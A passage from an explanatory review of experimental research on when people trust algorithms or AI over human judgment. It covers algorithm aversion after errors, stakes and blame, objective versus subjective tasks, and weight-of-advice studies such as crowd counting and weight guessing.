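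A reviewer may reverse correct answers as well as wrong ones. If a machine makes 10 errors in 100 cases, and the reviewer corrects 5 of them but also reverses 9 of the 90 correct answers, the total rises to 14 errors. This kind of review does more damage as the stakes rise. The reviewer would reduce the number of errors only by reversing fewer than 5 of the 90 correct answers.

Finally, the person who chooses may be blamed for an error even if someone else bears the loss. For example, a manager's superiors might deduct 30 points from her evaluation if a machine she chose made an error, but only 10 if a human did. Her expected penalty would be 3 points with the machine and 2 with the human, so she would protect herself by choosing the human, even though this doubles the number of errors. That choice is justified from her point of view but not from the patient's. This reason could well grow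 stronger with the stakes, since few people lose their jobs over minor errors.

### Losing confidence after a mistake

A well-known explanation for algorithm aversion is that people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in five studies with a total of 2,367 participants. In the first, participants played admissions officers and used real application data to predict how well business students had done compared with their classmates. Some participants first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model and the true results. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, a third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for another 10 applicants, which was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles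 of the truth.

The model earned an average of $1.78 and the participants' own forecasts $1.38. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Confidence in the model averaged 2.49 on a five-point scale among those who had seen only the model's forecasts and 3.04 among those who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own errors, which were larger on average, didn't significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves. Across the five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

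Two of the other studies asked participants to rank American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which people made nearly twice as much error as the model. Participants again avoided the model after seeing it perform. The effect persisted in another study where the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts, so people's pride in their own judgment can't be the whole explanation.

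This only partly explains the German students' choices. They never saw the algorithm fail, and in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who hadn't seen the model fail were more confident in it than in the human. Those studies also show that people abandon a better algorithm even when nobody could come to harm, so aversion doesn't require serious stakes. This explanation would produce a gap between serious and trivial services only if the students remembered more machine failures from the serious ones. They could have, because the news covers self-driving car crashes but not bad recipe recommendations, but neither experiment tested whether they did.

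Letting people alter the output seems to help. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found that, with real money at stake, more participants adopted a pricing algorithm when it only recommended prices than when it set them. Between 45 and 86 percent adopted it, depending on the round and on how much control they had to give up. Adoption declined over successive rounds, particularly when the algorithm set the prices. Participants may have lost confidence as they watched the algorithm work, though other explanations are possible.

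### Hoping for a near-perfect answer

Dietvorst and Bharti offer another explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. They propose that people care much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than about the difference between a bad forecast and a slightly worse one. For example, the gap between being exactly right and being off by 2 feels larger than the gap between being off by 10 and off by 12 (Chicago Booth, *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*).

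Someone with these preferences may choose a forecaster who is worse on average. Suppose, for illustration, that her displeasure equals the square root of the error. If an algorithm is always off by 4, her displeasure is always 2. If a human is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half, his average error is larger, at 4.5, but her average displeasure is only 1.5. She picks the human because he might be exactly right.

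Dietvorst and Bharti gave participants forecasting tasks that varied in predictability. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but on the less predictable tasks even that strategy rarely gives a perfect answer. Participants relied more on their own forecasts as the tasks became less predictable. Chicago Booth reports that they did so even when they recognized that the algorithm was better on average.

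The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* applies the idea to investing, driving and surgery, which it describes as less certain and arguably higher in stakes. Uncertainty and high stakes don't always occur together. The next spin of a roulette wheel is unpredictable even if the bet is one cent, while calculating a drug dose is predictable arithmetic, though an error could kill someone. If people avoid algorithms in medicine because medicine is uncertain, they might avoid them just as much when little is at stake.

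The theory doesn't fit the German experiment well. Each service either succeeded or failed, and the algorithm was more likely to succeed completely. A student who wanted the best chance of a perfect result should have picked the algorithm every time, unless she ignored the stated odds and imagined a brilliant doctor.

A related study described by Chicago Booth fits the students' choices better. People who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal kept to human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst interprets this to mean that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm meets a target, when they should ask whether it beats the human. If people set higher targets for serious tasks, they would behave much as the students did. A student might accept a 70 percent success rate from the AI for recipes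 but not for MRI scans, and would then choose the doctor without holding the doctor's 60 percent rate to the same standard.

People seem to set higher targets when more is at stake. In a survey reported in *Position* (2026), participants said that high accuracy and reliability would affect their trust in an AI more in high-stakes uses than in low-stakes ones, by an average of 0.65 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.85). They also rated most other qualities higher, so part of this difference may come from a general tendency to call everything more important when the subject is serious. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) found that people also hold AI to different standards of accuracy at work and in private, but did not identify the reason. Of the explanations considered here, a higher target for the machine alone best accounts for the gap between serious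 and trivial services. This explanation still needs to be tested by asking people for the lowest success rate they would accept from the algorithm and from the human.

### Responsibility and blame

The students' choices couldn't get anyone into trouble, but they may have imagined how it would feel to explain a death caused by a machine they had chosen. People who work with medical AI worry about this. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combines four surveys in which 132 of 275 respondents raised concerns about accountability for an AI's misdiagnosis. The pooled estimate was 38 percent, but results varied so much between surveys that the confidence interval runs from 9 to 73 percent.

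Fear of blame could also lead people to follow a machine too often instead of avoiding it. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, some British radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with a program that read chest X-rays, but they soon became comfortable overriding it.

How other people assign blame also matters. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) presented a malpractice case to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In the case, a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give a cancer patient either a standard or a nonstandard chemotherapy dose, and the patient was then harmed. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

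When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favorably than one who rejected it. Americans gave average ratings of 5.45 for accepting and 4.74 for rejecting, and German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting were statistically equivalent.

A doctor who rejects the standard dose has also departed from normal practice, which could by itself explain the low rating. But among Americans, doctors who gave the same dose were rated higher if the AI had recommended it. For the nonstandard dose, the scores were 5.16 with the AI's recommendation and 4.74 without it. For the standard dose, they were 5.45 and 5.03. The pattern was less consistent in the two German groups.

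So a doctor who rejects AI advice for fear of a lawsuit may be raising her risk of one. However, Tacconelli and colleagues described a doctor who consulted an AI and then decided herself. A hospital that lets a program read scans without a doctor might face more blame, and its choice is closer to the one the German students made.

### Later and contrary results

Other research on stakes has had mixed results. Filiz and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova in which an algorithm's error might wrongly deny someone a job contract or a loan. The study found that the seriousness of the consequences had no effect on people's aversion to algorithms. But participants didn't choose between an algorithm and a human with known success rates, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

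*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* reports two preregistered experiments in which participants acted as jurors. When a human judge and an AI reached conflicting judgments, participants were about as likely to defer to one as to the other. The German students, by contrast, chose the human more often for criminal files than for any other service. The researchers suggest that people value objectivity in criminal trials and expect it from an AI, which could offset their reluctance to rely on one. They also think the conflict between judge and AI may have affected the result.

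*Not all AI is created equal*, a meta-analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), pooled 440 results from earlier experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded to AI less favorably by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect. Responses were more negative in transportation and public safety than in business and management, which fits the idea that stakes matter, though these fields differ in many other ways. The aversion had shrunk almost to nothing in the most recent years, and it was smaller in more realistic studies. The German students made their choices about hypothetical services in November 2020, so fewer might choose the human if the experiment were repeated today. The gap between serious and trivial services could still remain.

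The other meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, covers more than 160 studies, according to MIT Sloan. Independent coders rated how capable people would consider AI in each setting and how far the task called for personal treatment. In one version of the analysis, when tasks needed little personal treatment, people preferred AI by 0.20 standard deviations where it seemed capable and humans by 0.70 where it seemed less capable. The researchers did not test stakes as a moderator. But their results suggest that, in any study of stakes, people may prefer humans for serious tasks simply because they believe machines are worse at them. Filiz and colleagues reduced that risk by stating the same success rates for all six services.

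People also respond differently when the AI offers advice and they make the decision. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to evaluate medical advice from an AI than from a human and seemed to need more evidence before accepting or rejecting it. This looks more like checking the AI's advice than refusing to use it, and high stakes can justify that checking.

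But raising the stakes doesn't reliably make people more careful with AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people almost stopped withholding judgment once they could consult an AI. The researchers expected paying for accuracy to make people withhold judgment more often, though less so when they had the AI. The payments made answers more accurate but didn't restore people's willingness to withhold judgment. Losing a bonus is much less serious than misreading a scan, and nobody had to choose between an AI and a human expert. Still, the same person might refuse to let an AI make a serious decision but accept its advice too readily when making the decision herself.

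## The consumer experiments on objective and subjective tasks

Filiz and colleagues varied how serious a service was but never asked the students how objective it seemed. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) focused on objectivity in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*. They ran four online lab studies with more than 1,400 participants and two online field studies with more than 56,000, and concluded that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. In their most useful experiment, they changed how objective a task seemed without changing the task itself, so a difference in potential harm can't easily explain the result. Whether people still think this way about current AI is less certain.

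### Ratings of 26 tasks

In one of the lab studies, participants rated how much they would trust a human or an algorithm with each of 26 tasks. Each participant rated only one of the two. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, later put the same questions to language models. They report that the original participants favored the human on 77 percent of the tasks, or about 20 of the 26. The algorithm did better on tasks like analyzing data and giving directions, which people saw as very objective and expected it to do better than a human expert. They expected the human expert to be better at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners. So when researchers say that people trust machines more on objective tasks, they mean more than on subjective tasks, not necessarily more than humans.

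*Let the Machine Decide* (2019), a summary for marketers by Castelo and colleagues, lists familiarity, consequences and objectiveness as properties of a task that affect whether people adopt an algorithm. Like the German students, people seemed less willing to rely on an algorithm when an error would be more serious. The summary gives no figure for this effect, and the experiments it describes manipulate objectivity but not stakes.

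However, stakes are unlikely to explain the result for objectivity, because the tasks that participants ranked as more objective often had higher stakes. Piloting a plane, diagnosing a disease and driving a subway train came near the objective end, while recommending gifts, movies and music came near the subjective end. If only stakes mattered, trust in algorithms would mostly have fallen as tasks became more objective, but it rose. Since stakes and objectivity often push trust in opposite directions in this list, a simple comparison of objective with subjective tasks may understate how much objectivity matters.

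The list has exceptions, such as hiring and firing employees or predicting whether an offender will commit another crime, which are serious but fall in the more subjective half. People may want a human for those tasks because they are both serious and subjective. Familiarity can also affect trust. Castelo and colleagues use Netflix's recommendations to illustrate how people come to rely on an algorithm they know, even though recommending a movie ranked second to last in objectivity. Part of the trust in algorithms that give directions could also come from years of using a phone for navigation.

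### Advertisements for advice on love and money

Trust ratings had no consequences for participants, so the researchers also measured what people did when they didn't know they were in a study. They ran four Facebook ads, offering either dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1 percent of people clicked on the ad offering a human and 0.5 percent on the ad offering an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8 and 1.6 percent. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), Boston University's summary of the research, reports this as no difference.

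Higher stakes are again a poor explanation for why people avoided the dating algorithm, since bad financial advice could cost someone her savings. But a click shows only that someone is interested in an adviser, and she might not rely on its advice. Someone who clicks on an ad for a human dating adviser may be lonely and want a person to talk to, even if she thinks the algorithm would find her a better partner. Facebook's software also chooses which users see an ad, so it may have shown the four ads to different kinds of people.

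A later study of the same two fields, finance and dating, found little evidence of algorithm aversion in either (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2024, cited in Antoniou, 2025, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*). *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's even when forecasting romantic attraction, though the forecasts were numerical estimates.

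### From what machines lack to what they can't do

Castelo and colleagues propose that people see logic and rationality as abilities that humans and machines share, but see emotion and intuition as human only. When people consider giving a machine a task, they ask which of these abilities a person would use for it. For example, someone choosing a birthday present for her father thinks about what would make him laugh, so the task seems to call for feeling, and she infers that a program would choose badly. Since people rarely adopt technology they expect to fail, she asks a shop assistant instead.

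Her reasoning fails if the machine can do the task by another method. A program with data on what ten thousand similar fathers kept and returned might choose a good present without understanding any of them. Castelo and colleagues thought the belief was already becoming less accurate in 2019. By then, machines could compose music, write poetry, predict hit songs and identify emotions from faces and voices, even if by very different means from people.

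The researchers tried two ways of making people more willing to use an algorithm for a subjective task, both of which should work if this explanation is right. One was to persuade people that the task needs logic more than feeling, and the other was to persuade them that the algorithm has some of the abilities they thought it lacked.

### The same task described differently

In the second field study, the researchers ran two Facebook ads for the same algorithm-based dating advice. One only mentioned the algorithm. The other, Boston University reports, cited studies to claim that relying on "objective, quantifiable data" is the best way to choose a partner. More people clicked on the second ad. In the lab, people saw algorithmic recommendations of movies and romantic partners as much more reliable when the description stressed that quantitative analysis is more helpful than intuition.

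The second ad made dating sound objective, but it also cited studies in favor of the method it was selling, which could raise clicks on an ad for almost anything. A better comparison would have been an ad that cited studies supporting the service without mentioning data. If that ad had done just as well, the word "studies" would be a simpler explanation than perceived objectivity.

The experiment on forecasting a stock index avoids this problem. All participants had the same task and could rely on an algorithm's prediction of the index's future value. Some read that stock prices depend on objective numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. The researchers also varied how human the algorithm seemed. In the human-like condition, participants read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions.

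When the algorithm seemed less human, the average reliance score was 0.41 for people who had read the objective description of the task and 0.22 for those who had read the subjective one. When it seemed more human, the scores were 0.40 and 0.36. Reading the passage about art and emotions therefore raised reliance by 0.14 when the task seemed subjective and made almost no difference when it seemed objective. If the passage had simply made algorithms sound more advanced, people should have relied on the algorithm more in both cases.

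This experiment is the best evidence that perceived objectivity has an effect of its own. The stock index was the same under either description, so an error would have done the same harm. Since the forecasting task was also the same, at least one of the first two groups probably relied on the algorithm too much or too little. We can't tell which group from the scores, because that depends on how accurate the forecasts were.

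The descriptions may still have changed more than how objective the task seemed. Someone who reads that feelings drive stock prices may conclude that nobody can predict prices well. Dietvorst and Bharti found that people turn away from algorithms when a task is hard to predict, so some of the drop might come from uncertainty. The drop could also be sensible, because if nervous investors really do move prices, a program that sees only company earnings will miss something important. To separate these explanations, a researcher could tell both groups how accurate the algorithm had been over the past hundred forecasts, then see whether the gap remained.

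Such evidence may persuade people less when a task seems subjective. Castelo and colleagues report that people were then less likely to believe that an algorithm was better than human judgment, even after seeing evidence that it was. Three quarters of the German students with the matchmaking service chose the algorithm, which seems to contradict this. But their pay depended on a pack of cards, so they could see for themselves that the algorithm had better odds. A claim that a program makes better matches is easier to doubt, because it depends on who judged the matches and how long after the first date they did so.

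### A belief about ability or a dislike of machines

A person could avoid the dating algorithm because she thinks it would choose badly or because she dislikes the idea of a machine choosing. Good evidence might change her mind in the first case but would be irrelevant in the second. The stock experiment favors the first explanation, because people who simply disliked algorithms should have disliked this one equally whether they had read about numerical indicators or investors' feelings.

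Antoniou set out to separate the two causes with a model from economics, adapted from work on gender discrimination. Someone judges the quality of an answer and knows whether a human or an algorithm gave it. She combines what she already believes about the source with what she can see in the answer itself. If *w* is the weight she puts on her prior belief, her estimate of the answer's quality is

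estimate = *w* × (prior belief about the source) + (1 − *w*) × (what she sees in the answer)

The weight *w* depends on how clearly she can see quality. It equals the precision of her prior belief divided by the sum of that precision and the precision of what she sees, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. It is close to 0 when she can easily check the answer and close to 1 when she can hardly judge it.

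Now give her two identical answers, one from a human and one from an algorithm. What she sees is the same for both, so that part cancels out when she compares them. Adding any dislike of algorithms, her aversion is

aversion = *w* × (belief about humans − belief about algorithms) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

Suppose she expects a quality of 70 from humans and 60 from algorithms, and her dislike of algorithms adds 3 points to her aversion. When an answer is hard to judge and *w* is 0.8, her aversion is 0.8 × 10 + 3 = 11. When it is easy to judge and *w* is 0.1, her aversion is 0.1 × 10 + 3 = 4. If she could see the quality perfectly, only the 3 points from dislike would remain. The part of her aversion that shrinks as answers become easier to judge therefore comes from belief, and the rest comes from dislike.

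Antoniou preregistered an experiment to test this and ran it online in March 2025 with 349 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant judged whether five answers to multiple-choice economics questions were correct. Half the participants had objective questions, such as the chance that a student picked at random would win a scholarship. The rest had subjective ones, such as whether capping rents would ease a city's housing crisis within five years. Antoniou told some participants that economists had provided the answers and others that AI chatbots had, and told a smaller control group nothing about the source. All three groups saw the same answers, three of which were correct. Participants earned 50 pence for each accurate judgment, on top of a fixed £1.50.

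The main measure was net votes, the number of answers a participant judged correct minus the number they judged incorrect. A participant who judged all five accurately would give 1 net vote. The averages below are calculated from Antoniou's regression results.

| Stated source of the answers | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | −0.59 | 0.94 |
| AI chatbots | −0.47 | 0.68 |
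| No source given | −1.63 | 0.33 |

On objective questions, the chatbots did very slightly better than the economists. On subjective questions, the economists led by 0.26 net votes, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.42). The gap did not differ significantly between the two types of question. Participants accepted more answers to objective questions when they knew the source, and naming a chatbot increased acceptance as much as naming an economist. Antoniou found no aversion to chatbots that belief or dislike would need to explain.

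The experiment was too small to rule out a modest preference for humans. Changing one judgment from incorrect to correct adds 2 net votes, so the economists' lead on subjective questions equaled about an eighth of an answer. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the data are compatible with a lead of up to 0.9 net votes, or almost half of one answer out of five. Antoniou calculates that the study had only about a 52 percent chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect, and cautions against treating the result as proof of no effect.

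The "subjective" questions may also not have been subjective in the way the model requires. They should have been harder to judge, but participants judged about 1.2 more answers accurately on them than on the objective questions. The housing question also calls for judgment but not much feeling, and people who think a machine can't understand love might still expect it to know some economics. Castelo and colleagues would probably predict a small gap here as well.

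The two theories also treat objectivity differently. In Antoniou's model, people hold a fixed belief about how able algorithms are and rely on that belief more when an answer is hard to check. Castelo and colleagues think the belief changes with the task, so the same person may expect an algorithm to beat a human at analyzing data and lose to one at matchmaking. Dislike could vary by task too. A woman might accept that a program would find her a better husband and still not want to tell her children that a program chose him. A model with one fixed level of dislike can't describe her. A researcher could look for people like her by asking participants to bet on whether an algorithm or a human would make the better match for a stranger, and then to choose between the two for themselves. Evidence of the algorithm's ability is unlikely to change the preference of those who bet on it but choose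 the human.

The null result may also have occurred because participants didn't have to compare a human with a machine. In a conference poster, Tatlidil (2020) reports that people took a human adviser's advice more often than an algorithm's in only two of three experiments, though they considered the human more trustworthy in all three. Tatlidil suggests that aversion may disappear when people aren't explicitly comparing the two. But the lack of a comparison can't fully explain the null result, because Castelo and colleagues found their effect across 26 tasks even though each participant rated either the human or the algorithm.

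In Antoniou's study, participants also rated their trust in algorithms and humans on six tasks, in questions modeled on those of Castelo and colleagues. Their average rating didn't significantly predict how many of the chatbots' answers they accepted. Their response to a single question about whether algorithms make accurate decisions did predict this, and each one-point increase on its five-point scale was associated with about 0.6 more net votes. People's stated trust in machines on imagined tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how they treat an actual answer.

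### Correcting a machine's errors

These experiments mostly measure what people think of an algorithm before they work with it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, studied what people think of a system as they use it and give it feedback. In the first of three experiments, participants reviewed a simulated system that finds objects in images. Some only marked whether it had classified an object correctly, while others corrected it by adjusting the box around the object. The researchers led some participants to believe that the system was learning from them, although it never changed.

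People who adjusted the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than people who only marked it right or wrong. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. Participants in every condition also thought it became less accurate over time, although its accuracy stayed the same.

The other two experiments used a system that identifies the topic of a text. Participants gave feedback by changing the list of words most relevant to the topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. Correcting the system no longer measurably affected trust or perceived accuracy. People were again wrong about whether the system was improving, since those in every condition thought it was.

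Honeycutt and colleagues had expected something like this. They reasoned that correcting an error, such as moving a misplaced box onto a dog in an image, reminds a person that the machine failed, while adding "goalkeeper" to a list of words about football adjusts the system to match her own judgment. If they are right, people may lose trust in a machine more easily on objective tasks, because they can see exactly when it is wrong. That would fit the robot experiment in which participants rated the robot as less competent at sorting than at motivating people.

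The comparison is limited because images and texts differ in more than objectivity. For example, a misplaced box is easier to spot than a poorly chosen word. In the text task, only the choice of words was subjective, since a text's topic often has a right answer. The researchers also didn't ask whether people would have preferred a human. Still, the results suggest a risk in Castelo and colleagues' advice that marketers make subjective tasks seem more objective. A dating service that promises an 82 percent match may win more customers than one that promises a good feeling, but those customers can also complain that the number was wrong if the date goes badly.

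### Whether the belief still fits current AI

Castelo and colleagues asked about "an algorithm", which in 2019 probably brought to mind a formula or a recommendation engine. Language models can write a wedding speech or comfort someone after a bereavement well enough that people ask them to. Using one regularly might raise reliance much as the passage about art, music and emotions did in the stock experiment. If so, the difference between objective and subjective tasks should be smaller among people who use these models often, and smaller now than in 2019.

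Some evidence points that way. Antoniou's participants accepted chatbots' answers about as readily as economists' answers, and in the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues the general aversion to AI had almost disappeared in the most recent years. But neither result shows that people now think AI can feel, and the recent studies in which people described AI teammates as competent but lacking warmth suggest that they don't. People may have come to expect better work from machines on subjective tasks while still believing that machines have no feelings.

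Language models have given trust ratings similar to people's. When Bo and colleagues asked eight models the trust questions in mid-2024, all eight rated human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale. The models tended to favor humans more strongly on the same tasks where the original participants did. In January 2026, the researchers repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The average gap was close to zero, but the models still favored humans on subjective and interpretive tasks. Models learn from what people write, so their ratings may reflect attitudes in that writing. The ratings aren't evidence of what people believe today, and Bo and colleagues warn that newer models may be less suitable for simulating people.

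The researchers found that the models' preference for humans depended partly on how the algorithm was described. The preference shrank when the algorithm had a title to match the human's, such as "autonomous driving algorithm", and grew when it was called an "LLM agent". Wording could affect studies of people in the same way. A survey that compares a cardiologist with an unspecified algorithm, for example, states only the human's qualification. Some of the aversion to algorithms that researchers have found might disappear if participants knew that the algorithm was built for the job.

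People who expect machines to do badly at subjective tasks are undervaluing them only if the machines do better than expected. Antoniou's experiment can't show whether they do, because she selected chatbot answers with the same mix of right and wrong as the economists'. Some tasks that seem to depend on feeling have measurable results. To measure persuasion, for example, a researcher can ask people to donate to a charity and record how much they give. If people predicted that an agent would raise less than a skilled fundraiser and it raised more, they would have undervalued it, whether or not it understood why people give.

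## Counting crowds and estimating numbers: when people prefer the machine's answer

When a task has a numerical answer, researchers can measure how far people follow advice without asking how much they trust the adviser. In several experiments, researchers gave people identical or equally accurate numbers and attributed some to a machine and others to humans. Participants often moved their estimates further toward a number when they were told it came from a machine, a tendency psychologists call algorithm appreciation. Because the machine's advice was no more accurate, this preference alone doesn't show that people know what machines are good at.

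### Measuring how far an estimate moves

The participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then estimates again. Her weight of advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The result is 0 if she keeps her first guess, 0.5 if she moves halfway to the advice and 1 if she adopts it. The formula gives odd results when the first guess is already close to the advice. Someone who guesses 199, is told 200 and drops to 190 has a weight of −9. Logg and colleagues therefore counted anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1.

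A person who gets advice from one other person, picked at random, should generally average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Logg and colleagues cite research showing that people usually move only 30 to 35 percent of the way toward the advice, partly because they overrate their own judgment. So someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.3 may be overconfident rather than suspicious of machines. Bogert (2021) argues in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms* that this ambiguity affects much of the earlier research. Researchers can avoid it by giving two groups the same advice, telling one that it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from people. Both groups are likely to be overconfident, so a difference between them should come from the label.

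### Identical advice from an algorithm and from people

In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, participants guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study. Averaging is a simple algorithm, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the number to either an algorithm or people. They used the same method for two other tasks.

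| Task | Participants | Weight of advice from an "algorithm" | Weight of advice from "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting where songs would rank on a music chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Participants preferred the algorithm almost as strongly for romantic attraction, the most subjective topic the researchers could think of, as for body weight. Castelo and colleagues found that people expected a human to give better dating advice, but that human was an expert, while Logg and colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary people. Both results can be true, because someone might trust an algorithm more than 48 strangers but trust a professional matchmaker more than the algorithm.

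Logg and colleagues asked 119 other researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. On average, they expected participants to give people's advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. The actual difference was about as large but favored the algorithm.

Participants also preferred the algorithm when they chose directly between its advice about the man's weight and another participant's, with 39 of 52 choosing the algorithm. Tatlidil's suggestion that people turn against algorithms when they compare them with humans therefore doesn't fit this task.

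### Exceptions for experts and for one's own judgment

In another experiment, participants chose whose estimate of how American states rank by airline passengers would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88 percent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 percent of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Participants were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases but more confident in themselves than in another participant, which seems to explain the difference.

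These participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, so their choices are consistent with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people avoid a better model after seeing it err.

Experts were the other exception. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 70 American national security professionals and 301 people recruited online. One question was about the man's weight, and the others were about the probability of a business or political event, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. The online participants relied more on advice from the algorithm than on advice from people, while the professionals relied little on either. The two groups forecast about equally well with advice from people, but the online participants did better than the professionals with advice from the algorithm because they used it more.

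The professionals discounted advice from people and algorithms alike, so they weren't averse to algorithms in particular. The researchers scored only three forecasts, so it's hard to tell how much this habit hurts accuracy in general. On one of the three, the advice gave a 12 percent chance to an event that then happened, so ignoring the advice would have been wise.

### Crowds of 15 and crowds of 5,000

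In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) tested whether people rely on an algorithm more as a task gets harder. In three preregistered experiments, about 1,500 participants estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds. Each participant saw ten photos, five easy and five hard, showing between 15 and 5,000 people. Each easy photo was an enlarged corner of a hard one, so the two were similar apart from the number of people. The advice supposedly came from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct number.

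In the first experiment, participants gave the algorithm about 0.11 more weight than the crowd on easy photos and about 0.14 more on hard ones. In all three experiments, this preference for the algorithm was between 0.035 and 0.038 larger on hard photos than on easy ones. In the second experiment, where each participant received advice from both sources, the preference for the algorithm was clear only on hard photos.

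When people find a task hard, they want more help from any source, not just an algorithm. In the first experiment, people gave the crowd's advice about 0.13 more weight on a hard photo than on an easy one, and gave the algorithm's advice about 0.17 more. Only about a fifth of the increase for the algorithm was specific to it.

Other studies found different effects of difficulty. Logg and colleagues found no link between how hard participants found the weight-guessing task and how much advice they took. Dietvorst and Bharti found that people relied on algorithms less as outcomes became less predictable. These results may differ because a task can be hard for a person without being uncertain. A photo of 3,000 people has a definite count that a patient person could find, and people may expect a computer to find it quickly. Next year's stock price is hard for anyone to predict, so people may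 see less reason to think a computer can do it.

### When the advice was wrong

In their third experiment, Bogert and colleagues doubled the correct number in half of the advice. Participants gave this bad advice less weight, and the drop was larger for the algorithm (more than 0.14) than for the crowd (about 0.11). But the reported figures imply that participants still favored the algorithm, by a smaller margin. On an easy photo, they gave it about 0.09 more weight than the crowd when the advice was correct and about 0.06 more when it was doubled.

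Participants could discount bad advice only if they noticed it was bad. Anyone can see that a photo of 20 people doesn't show 40, but 4,000 is a believable answer for a photo of 2,000. Consistent with this, the results imply that participants gave correct advice more weight than bad advice on easy photos, but about equal weight on hard ones. If so, they relied on the algorithm most on the hard photos, where they were least able to tell that it was wrong.

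Following bad advice can improve an estimate. Suppose a photo shows 1,000 people, the algorithm says 2,000, and two participants each give the advice a weight of 0.4. One first guesses 600 and moves to 1,160, so her error falls from 400 to 160. The other first guesses 900 and moves to 1,340, so his error rises from 100 to 340. Because the weight of advice is the same in both cases, a researcher who wants to know whether people relied on advice wisely also has to measure their accuracy.

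### Counting dots and interpreting pictures

In *Social influences in the digital era*, Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini (2022) compared a counting task with an interpretation task. In the first of two online studies, 156 people saw images of 138 to 288 white dots for seven seconds each, too briefly to count them. They then saw one estimate from an AI and one from a human before giving their own. One estimate was 15 percent too high and the other 15 percent too low. The AI gave the high estimate for about half of the participants and the low one for the rest, so a general tendency to guess high or low couldn't favor either adviser.

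The researchers used the distance between a participant's estimate and each adviser's number, divided by the participant's estimate, rather than weight of advice. Participants' estimates were slightly closer to the AI's number (an average distance of 0.26) than to the human's (0.31), and the difference was statistically significant. The AI's influence persisted when participants later estimated the same images without advice. Their estimates were about 35 dots higher than in the first round if the AI had guessed high, and about 16 dots higher if it had guessed low.

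In the second study, 102 other people interpreted illustrations from the card game Dixit. Each picture came with two concepts, such as "serenity" and "freedom", one supposedly chosen by an AI and the other by a human. Participants marked on an 11-point scale which concept fitted better. The researchers assigned the concepts to the two sources at random, so neither source had better ideas. The average rating was about a quarter of a point from the middle of the scale, toward the human's concept.

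Together, the two studies fit the idea that people follow machines more on objective tasks and humans more on subjective ones, perhaps because they think interpretation needs feeling. But the tasks also differed in other ways, such as giving participants seven seconds to look at the dots and unlimited time for the pictures. In the picture study, participants also gave no answer before seeing the advice, so some may have preferred the human's concept anyway, although random assignment makes this unlikely to explain the average result. Riva and colleagues warn that their results may not last as AI gets better at interpreting images.

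### Why following the label isn't calibration

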